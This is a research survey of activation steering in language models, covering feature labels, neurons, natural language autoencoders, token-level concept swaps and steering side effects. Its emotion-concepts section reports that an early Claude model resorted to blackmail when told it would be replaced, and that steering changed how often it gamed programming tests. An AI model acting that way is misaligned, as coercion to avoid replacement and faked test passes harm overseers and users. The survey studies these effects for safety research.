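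The model breaking down could explain the change at +500, where most answers repeated phrases, but results from a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B rule it out as a general explanation. Steering that feature at strength −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share using a collective voice ("we could say we'd go with…") from 5.6 to 100 per cent. These answers were as coherent as unsteered ones by every measure the researchers used.

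Reversals this clean are probably uncommon. The researchers screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features for the same pattern and found no other coherent case, although many features had already damaged the text at strengths where a switch might have appeared. One feature, labelled as about humans creating art, behaved much as its label suggests. Words from the target topic group appeared in none of the answers at a strength of −1000, half at 0 and nearly all at +500.

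Labels can also fail to predict what features do in combination. Three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers suppressed all three, the recipe kept its layout but lost its contents, and began with the heading "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

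A push of that size in any direction might have the same effect, so the researchers also tested 50 random directions, each scaled to distort the activations by the same amount. Placeholder codes appeared in place of content in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions. Five other sets of three features produced no such text in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. The effect therefore depends on these particular features, but the evidence is only seven answers, six of which came from the recipe and the tyre instructions.

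Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives an extreme example of how much steering strength can matter. Hewitt trained a single vector to steer the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. One of the tasks was writing in a negative tone. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Under the usual view that concepts are directions, adding more of a vector should strengthen the same concept, and adding two vectors should produce both concepts.

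Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they show that this is possible but are weak evidence of how often ordinary features do it. Hewitt answers that averages of activations and SAE features are no more natural than trained vectors, and that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. That is a fair challenge to the theory, but the Gemma result matters more to someone making a correction because it involves a feature that nobody designed to change its meaning.

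The evidence on labels is more mixed than these cases suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen found that tags matched to what activates a feature mostly described what the feature added to the text. But nearly all their tags were topics, and a feature that responds to baseball can be expected to promote words about baseball. The clearest failures in the steering grids involve ways of speaking. Most corrections that matter for safety concern how a model behaves, not what it talks about, so the better results on topics may not carry over to them.

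One remedy is to label a feature by its effect on the output. Another is to look at how later parts of the model use it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suggest testing a range of steering strengths and comparing the results with those from random directions of the same size.

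### The same push on different inputs

A direction that works on average may do little for the prompt someone needs to fix. Earlier research had already found steering to be brittle and dependent on the input. One reason is that adding 2 gives different results for the activations (3, 4) and (0, 4), and later layers may respond to them quite differently.

With the three Qwen features suppressed, placeholder text appeared in 4 of 12 recipes, 2 of 12 sets of instructions for changing a tyre, and 1 of 36 answers to open questions about the model's interests. The engine explanation looped instead. The researchers suggest that rigid formats are more prone to placeholder text because a recipe without ingredients is still recognisable as a recipe.

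How often the disclaimers appear without steering also depends on the prompt. They appeared in 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity, but in only 23 per cent of answers to eight other introspective prompts. Steering at +500 reduced these rates to 34.4 and 2 per cent respectively, so the size of the reduction also depended on the prompts.

Twelve answers to the same question have much in common, so 96 answers to eight questions are weaker evidence than one answer to each of 96 questions. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen allowed for this, the likely range for the rate of disclaimers without steering widened from 79–93 per cent to 77–97 per cent. The range widened more for rarer outcomes. Trying a correction on five prompts therefore shows rather little about how it will work on a sixth.

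Average scores can hide the same problem, as Steerling's did when Guide Labs averaged concept and quality scores separately. AXBENCH is stricter because it scores each answer before averaging, but a mediocre method that scores 1 on every answer still gets the same result as an unreliable one that scores 2 on half and 0 on the rest.

Choosing the steering strength separately for each input would help. *MetaSteer* does roughly this by making its changes depend on the context. Neurons already adjust to the input in a similar way, because each one computes its own activation from the text. Steering with a neuron's output vector bypasses this computation and adds the same amount everywhere.

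### Steering with neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons had seemed unreadable. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the typical neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The standard explanation was superposition, which would mean that each neuron helps represent several concepts.

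In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. They picked the neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the passages that activate each neuron, automatic descriptions of it and the words it promotes. This needed no SAE or labelled examples. The same neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. If the steering result holds up on other models, the main practical argument for training an SAE first becomes much weaker, since a person could look for "bone spur" or "flattery" among the neurons the model already has.

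Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that neurons had looked harder to interpret than they are because earlier studies focused on what makes a neuron fire, not on what it adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. Its automatic description, written from the inputs, doesn't mention the name, which suggests that neurons are easier to describe by what they add. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

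In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes the wider claim that the famous examples of superposition were misreadings. Cammarata argues that neurons group related things, and that the groups look arbitrary only to someone who hasn't seen them grow. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

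A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from another Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its neurons, grouped into "experts", for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those experts raised the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. Given only the description, another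 model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the damage caused by switching the neuron off.

Random text is an easy comparison, since a description such as "baseball" distinguishes a sports report from almost any other text. The imitation test is better evidence because it is harder and measures the neuron's effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations. The paper accepts that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

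Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in reply, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, that the sparsity figures all came from one model, and repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, that number rose about twentyfold, which suggests that the larger models are not easier to read. The total number of neurons grew even faster, so the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent.

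These findings are compatible. Each neuron may have a describable role while the number of neurons behind each token grows with model size. The reply weakens the claim that whole models are easy to follow, but not the claim that a single neuron has a meaning. A person who wants to correct one behaviour needs only the neurons involved in it, which may be few. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features can, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task.

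A hundred named parts is still a long record for one correction, and facts raise the same difficulty. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represented related concepts. Someone could read what each neuron represents, but would have to change many of them to make the model say the Space Needle is somewhere else.

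## Editing a written description of the model's state

A newer method lets a person write a correction by editing a few sentences instead of listing changes to neurons or features. One model describes an activation in English, the person rewrites part of the description, and a second model turns the new wording into a change to the activation.

### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study.

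- The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
- The *activation reconstructor* reads only that description and outputs an activation. It keeps the copy's layers up to the one where the activation came from, followed by a short trained calculation.

Training minimises the distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

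L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length one, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from that description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small reconstruction error.

The usual score is the share of variance explained:

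share explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄, and L is 0.24, the share explained is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write summaries guessing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and trained both models on these first. This initial training alone brought the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the descriptions kept the style of the summaries through later training.

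Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the meaning of the text rather than in a private code between the two models. This matters for corrections because people only know how to edit the meaning.

### Turning an edit into a change

The person rewrites the description, and the reconstructor converts both versions into activations. The difference between them gives a direction:

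Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the original text gives (0.5, 0.8) and the edited text gives (0.8, 0.4), then Δ is (0.3, −0.4), or (0.6, −0.8) after scaling to length one. With a steering strength α of 0.5, the method adds 2.5 times that direction, and the activation becomes (4.5, 2).

The reconstructions are imperfect, but subtracting one from the other should largely cancel the errors they share, including false statements that the person left alone. However, rescaling discards the length of Δ, so changing one adjective can move the activation as far as rewriting the whole description. The person also still has to find a suitable α by trial.

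Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and added the resulting direction only at the line break.

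When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50 per cent. Some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so even a successful edit broke the couplet's rhyme. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

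### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

The couplet is weak evidence that the description captured a plan. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The descriptions did mention it, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them, for instance turning "even is rewarded" into "even is penalized". They averaged the directions from five descriptions of the token for the formula's last character, and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

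The edit didn't replace "even" with "odd", so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to say a word from the new text. Something between the reward and the answer had to change, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number.

That reading is reasonable, but the edit may instead have only weakened the information about the reward. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user had asked, so such an edit would also produce odd numbers, even if the model did not treat even ones as penalised. Asking for any number, rather than an odd one, would help separate the two explanations, because the model should then favour odd numbers only if it treats even ones as penalised. The behaviour also varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through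 Anthropic's public interface.

### Using one edit many times

Both experiments changed a single token in a single prompt. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) instead used edited descriptions to change a recurring behavior. Models that reason in writing often check their work in a paragraph that starts with "Wait" or "But", and many of these checks don't change the answer.

Vitenko trained an NLA on the small model Qwen3 1.7B and took one correct solution to a competition problem, with 35 places where the next paragraph began with such a word. The last paragraph of each description was a prediction of what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed prediction that the solution would simply continue, then averaged the 35 differences into one direction. While the model solved new problems, Vitenko added this direction at every paragraph break after the first 255 tokens.

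On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model wrote 45.8 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it wrote 31.3 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by between 3 and 7 points for models of every size. The direction suppresses useful checks as well as useless ones. At one of the 35 places, the model had just detected a mismatch between the area it had calculated, 624, and the 288 given in the problem. The edit replaced that check with "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."

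An edit's wording was also a poor guide to its effect. Vitenko built a second direction from the opposite edit, which predicted "Wait, let me double-check that." The second direction didn't make the model check more often, but reversing the first one did.

Vitenko didn't test whether the verbalizer's descriptions were needed. The reconstructor can produce a direction from any two texts, so two handwritten sentences might have worked equally well. A successful edit is therefore better evidence about the reconstructor than about the truth of the original description. *UniSteer* (2026) edits activations without a verbalizer. It runs a trained transformation backwards, conditioned on a text describing the current state, and then forwards, conditioned on a text describing the desired state.

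### False details

Descriptions often contain plainly false statements. The one for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the theme of a text were true more often than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. They advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving little weight to any single detail, and confirming findings by other methods. A correction that changes "the user is a native Russian speaker" is therefore safer if the same idea appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

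These tests covered only statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. People making corrections mostly want to edit statements about what the model intends or believes, and they can't check those against the text. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

A description with a good reconstruction score may still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. A similar system that Chalnev developed independently provides some evidence for this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but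 simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the score mostly confirmed "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

More training doesn't reliably make false statements less common. Their rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models, although one might expect it to fall, since removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the recipe on three open models and found that false statements became more common as reconstruction improved.

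Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true statements directly, using a language model as the judge. Doing this during a short final phase of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but also less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The gain in accuracy would not make up for these losses for someone making corrections, because she can edit a concept only if the description mentions it.

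### Swapping one word for another

A more limited method avoids free text, and with it the invented details. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the *Jacobian lens*, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. They measure how a small change to an activation affects the model's final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

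J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction per token. Moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. Ranking tokens by how far an activation lies along their directions gives a short list of words.

To exchange two concepts, the researchers read how much of each is in the activation and swap the amounts. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are the first two axes of a space with three dimensions. The activation (3, 0.5, 4) then becomes (0.5, 3, 4), and everything outside the two directions stays as it was. Real directions overlap, so the general formula is

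h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V holds the two directions, c holds the amounts of each that together best reproduce the activation, and σ swaps them.

Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed its answer to 6, although neither animal's name was in the prompt. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the intermediate produced the answer that matched the new one in 54 per cent of cases on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model calculated a new answer from the new animal, and not that the "ant" direction just contains some "6".

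The swaps carried over less well to other questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was applied at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worked poorly. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their own direction before the swap. All these swaps replaced a correct idea with a wrong one, so the success rates measure control over the answer, not how often someone could repair a real mistake.

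The same paper gives another reason to be careful with reconstruction scores. Gurnee and colleagues estimated the full representation of an intermediate concept and split it into a part along the lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer on 61 per cent of prompts, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28 per cent. An NLA could therefore explain 70 per cent of an activation's variance and still misdescribe the small part that most affects the answer.

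The lens only has directions for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words on its list relate to each other. Anthropic has since described a newer version, the J++ lens, which detects intermediate concepts more reliably. Neuronpedia, which offers an online tool called *Jacobian Lens* for trying such swaps on open models, warns that smaller models are easy to steer too strongly and need swaps at fewer layers.

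A swap can also change what a model reports without changing what it does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. Someone who checked the correction only by questioning the model would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

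## Side effects of steering

Steering changes an activation that also carries everything else the model is using at that point, so strengthening or weakening one concept usually changes others too. These side effects can be hard to notice because the answers often stay fluent, and the changes appear only when somebody tests for something the steering wasn't meant to alter.

### How moving one concept moves another

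Steering one concept can unintentionally change another. In the earlier example, the activation is h = (3, 4) and the steered concept lies along d = (1, 0). Suppose a second concept lies along e = (0.6, 0.8), so its reading is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.0. Adding 2 along d gives (5, 4) and raises the second reading to 6.2. Starting again from the original activation, removing the first concept gives (0, 4) and lowers the second reading to 3.2, while clamping the first concept to 10 raises it to 9.2.

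In general, adding α along d changes the reading along e by

α(d · e)

Here d · e is 0.6, so the second concept changes by 0.6 times the size of each push. The change is zero only if the two directions are at right angles, and under superposition not every pair of concept directions can be at right angles.

Steering can also push an activation outside the range the later layers were trained on. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests that adding a constant may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. This can do harm even when no other concept overlaps with the steered one, and it tends to damage the model's output generally, starting with fluency.

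Later layers affect the side effects of steering even when the activation stays within its normal range. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the later layers keep the first unchanged but add half of it to the second. A push along (1, 0) then becomes (1, 0.5), so a concept represented by (0, 1) after those layers moves by half the push, even though the two directions were at right angles where the steering was applied. A push along (0, 1) stays the same and doesn't affect the first concept. Steering one concept can therefore change another without the reverse being true, and later layers can make a side effect larger or smaller.

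Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that weak steering sometimes improved a model's scores on tests unrelated to the target. When they reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. General damage would have lowered the scores in both directions, so these changes probably came from overlap between concepts.

### The 29-feature study

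In October 2024, Anthropic published the first careful measurements of the side effects of steering a production model with labelled features. The researchers chose 29 of the millions of features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly ones related to social bias and politics, and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and with questions about medical research. Strengths between −5 and 5 caused little loss of accuracy for any of the 29 features, but accuracy fell steeply outside that range.

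Durmus and colleagues (2024) steered a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" (*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*). Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it chose "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At strength 12, it talked about schoolteachers and never completed the sentence.

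Steering had side effects on bias even within the range that looked safe. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that invite answers based on stereotypes. Increasing the strength of the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent, although the label might suggest it would fall. It also raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, even though the feature isn't especially active on text about age. On political questions, a feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the feature for immigration changed it by 3.9 per cent.

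Broad effects were sometimes useful. Turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives" to strength 5 lowered age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent without making the answers less accurate. Steering with a "neutrality" feature reduced bias in all nine categories but made the answers somewhat less accurate. These results were estimated from ten sampled answers to each multiple-choice question, so the smaller differences may be noise.

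Prompts had similar side effects. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16 per cent of the time when the researchers told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51 per cent of the time when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. People who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, and the model presumably learned that association from their writing. Some of the apparent faults in steering may therefore be associations that any method would trigger.

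### Links between safety behaviours

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer three models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), aiming to change harmful answers, hallucination or bias. After each intervention, they used 17 datasets to measure other behaviours, including flattery, reasoning, moral judgement and political views.

Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square change over all the datasets that the steering wasn't aimed at:

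entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

If three such scores change by +10, −10 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but the entanglement is about 8.2 because squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling out. Squaring also counts accidental improvements as much as accidental losses of the same size, so entanglement measures how much the scores changed, not how much worse they got.

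Steering hardly affected reasoning, with entanglement below 2 per cent throughout. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, by over 10 per cent in Llama and around 5 per cent in the other two models. Testing a steered model only on exam questions would have missed most of these changes.

The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against hallucination made Gemma choose left-leaning answers more often, while it made Llama choose right-leaning ones more often. In some runs on Qwen, reducing one kind of bias (guessing from stereotypes) increased another (agreeing with toxic statements about a group).

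The side effects also depended on how the researchers found the direction. They tried to stop Llama from making unsupported claims with two different directions, one taken from the difference between average activations and the other from the main axis along which the activations varied. Steering with the first made the model contradict a supplied text more often, while steering with the second made it do so less often. A colleague who read only "reduced hallucination" in a record of either intervention would not know which side effect to expect.

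### Three tests of specificity

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) use *specificity* to mean leaving a model's other behaviour unchanged, and they distinguish three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour close to the target. Robust specificity means that it still preserves that nearby behaviour on unusual inputs.

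Their example is overrefusal, where a model refuses a harmless question, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a dangerous one. Steering should make the model answer these questions while still refusing harmful ones. They tried five methods on four models. The table gives results for the simplest method, which uses the difference between average activations as the steering direction. They included examples of proper refusals when computing this direction. Each cell shows the score before and after steering, in per cent.

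| Model | Harmless questions answered | MMLU | Safety on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 |

The correction worked on every model, and most of the losses were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception in the table is the fall from 95 to 87, which came with the largest gain. The losses also depended on the method. A direction trained to make the desired answers more likely cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62 to 33 and improved its answers to harmless questions by only four points.

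The results were worse in the third test, where steering weakened all four models' refusals of disguised harmful requests. Adding examples of proper refusals to the data made little difference to any of these results. A correction can therefore preserve related behaviour on inputs like those used to build it but damage that behaviour on other inputs.

Steering sometimes mostly affects outputs it wasn't meant to change. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. The difference didn't show in overall scores. Raedler, Li and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, which would make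 concepts overlap more. This is a workshop paper on small-scale experiments, so it can't show how general the problem is, but nearly every model that people talk to has been fine-tuned.

### Side effects compared with a prompt's

Although prompting beat most steering methods at introducing a concept, steering might still be the better choice if it disturbed the model's other behavior less. Yang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by comparing 23 methods, including prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They combined eleven equally weighted measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and truthfulness.

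Every steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a good prompt also caused more side effects. The best-performing method, A-PSR, uses a learned direction and adjusts its strength for each token. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, more than prompting did, but lowered the other measures by an average of 12 per cent of their range. Directions computed from averages or taken from a sparse autoencoder generally had a worse balance between concept expression and side effects than directions trained for steering.

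The side effects were often larger in languages other than English. Yang and colleagues built each intervention from English examples, then tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the smaller model's results, again on scales from 0 to 2, with the English figure first and the average for the other four languages second.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance to the prompt | Loss of fluency |
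|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The concept carried over almost perfectly, and a person checking the correction would look at that first. But the other losses more than doubled when steering used the plain difference between averages.

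Unlike a prompt, steering has an adjustable strength, and someone who needs a very strong effect may accept the side effects. But when steering is used to repair errors, it may spoil more answers than it fixes, even at a carefully chosen strength. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tests steering against errors that arise when a cue in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion, leads the model to a wrong answer. Steering corrected 7 to 20 per cent of those errors and preserved at least 90 per cent of the correct answers. If a cue misled a model on 20 questions out of 100 and the model got the other 80 right, steering would fix between one and four answers and could spoil as many as eight. The real loss may be smaller, since 90 per cent is a minimum, but a high preservation rate doesn't guarantee a net gain.

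### Emotion concepts and distant behaviour

In most of these studies the affected behaviour was at least a neighbour of the target. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes effects on behaviour that few people would think to check. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one, and extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. (Whether the model feels anything is a separate question, which these experiments don't address.)

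Researchers also steered the model in a fictional scenario where it handles a company's email and learns that another AI system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Steering in these two directions had the same effects on how often the model cheated at programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly, by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job.

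Turning down "nervous" also made blackmail more common. A developer might well try that change to make an assistant less hesitant, and would have no reason from the label to test for blackmail afterwards. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail too, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with.

Reading the model's answers wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. When the researchers turned "calm" down, the cheating came with outbursts in capital letters. When they turned "desperate" up, cheating increased just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. These results show that a concept's name can be accurate and still give little idea of what the concept influences. They come from deliberate stress tests on one model, so they don't establish how often an ordinary correction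 would have such effects.

### Reducing the side effects

If someone knows which neighbouring concept to protect, geometry offers a simple remedy. Subtract from the steering direction whatever part of it lies along the neighbour:

d′ = d − (d · e)e

In the earlier example, this gives (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length one. Adding 2 along the new direction turns (3, 4) into (4.6, 2.8). The reading along e is still 5.0, but the target rises by 1.6 instead of 2. The second number, which the original push did not change, falls from 4 to 2.8, and this shifts other concepts that depend on it.

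One method that Goyal and Daumé tested works on this principle. It protects the direction for proper refusals, and it removes the adjusted direction instead of adding it. On ordinary harmful requests, it changed safety by between −3 and +5 points across the four models, which was better than most of the alternatives. But like the other methods, it failed the test with disguised requests. Protecting a direction seems to protect a behaviour only on inputs where the model represents that behaviour in the usual way.

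SAE-targeted steering, which Chalnev and colleagues proposed in 2024, works from measured effects instead of angles. As *STR* (2026) explains, it first learns a linear model of how steering vectors change the features of a sparse autoencoder:

changes in the features ≈ M · v

Here v is a steering vector and M is a table learned from examples. The method looks for a v that raises the chosen feature and changes the others as little as possible. This can catch side effects that the angle between two directions would miss, but it can't prevent changes to anything the autoencoder has no feature for.

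*STR* replaces one of the model's feed-forward blocks with a network trained on examples of both the behaviour to change and the behaviour to preserve. A colleague would find this network harder to review than a shift along one named direction.

Another approach is to steer less often. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a classifier to identify inputs likely to cause trouble and steering only on those, so that most requests pass through an unmodified model. Siu and colleagues tested this idea, known as *conditional steering*, on their three targets. Without any safeguard, the strongest directions often had more than twice the side effects of directions screened to limit changes to ordinary answers. Conditional steering kept the strong effect on harmful answers and hallucination while removing much of the extra damage.

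Conditional steering did badly on bias, probably because questions that invite stereotypes look much like ordinary questions, so the steering switched on too often. It also doesn't reduce side effects on the inputs that trigger it. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama from contradicting a supplied text, the model became far more biased in its explicit statements and gave worse answers to moral questions.

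### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every behaviour after every correction takes a lot of work, so it would help to predict which behaviours a correction will change. People usually do this by comparing directions, assuming that steering a concept affects the concepts whose directions are most similar to its own. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using 67 behaviours, from conciseness to admitting uncertainty, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered each behaviour they could control, at strengths low enough to keep the text coherent, and had another model rate every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

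Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs of behaviours were linked, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The typical linked behaviour moved by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. About 64 per cent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. Someone who steers a model to show more initiative can therefore expect longer explanations too, and will probably find them acceptable.

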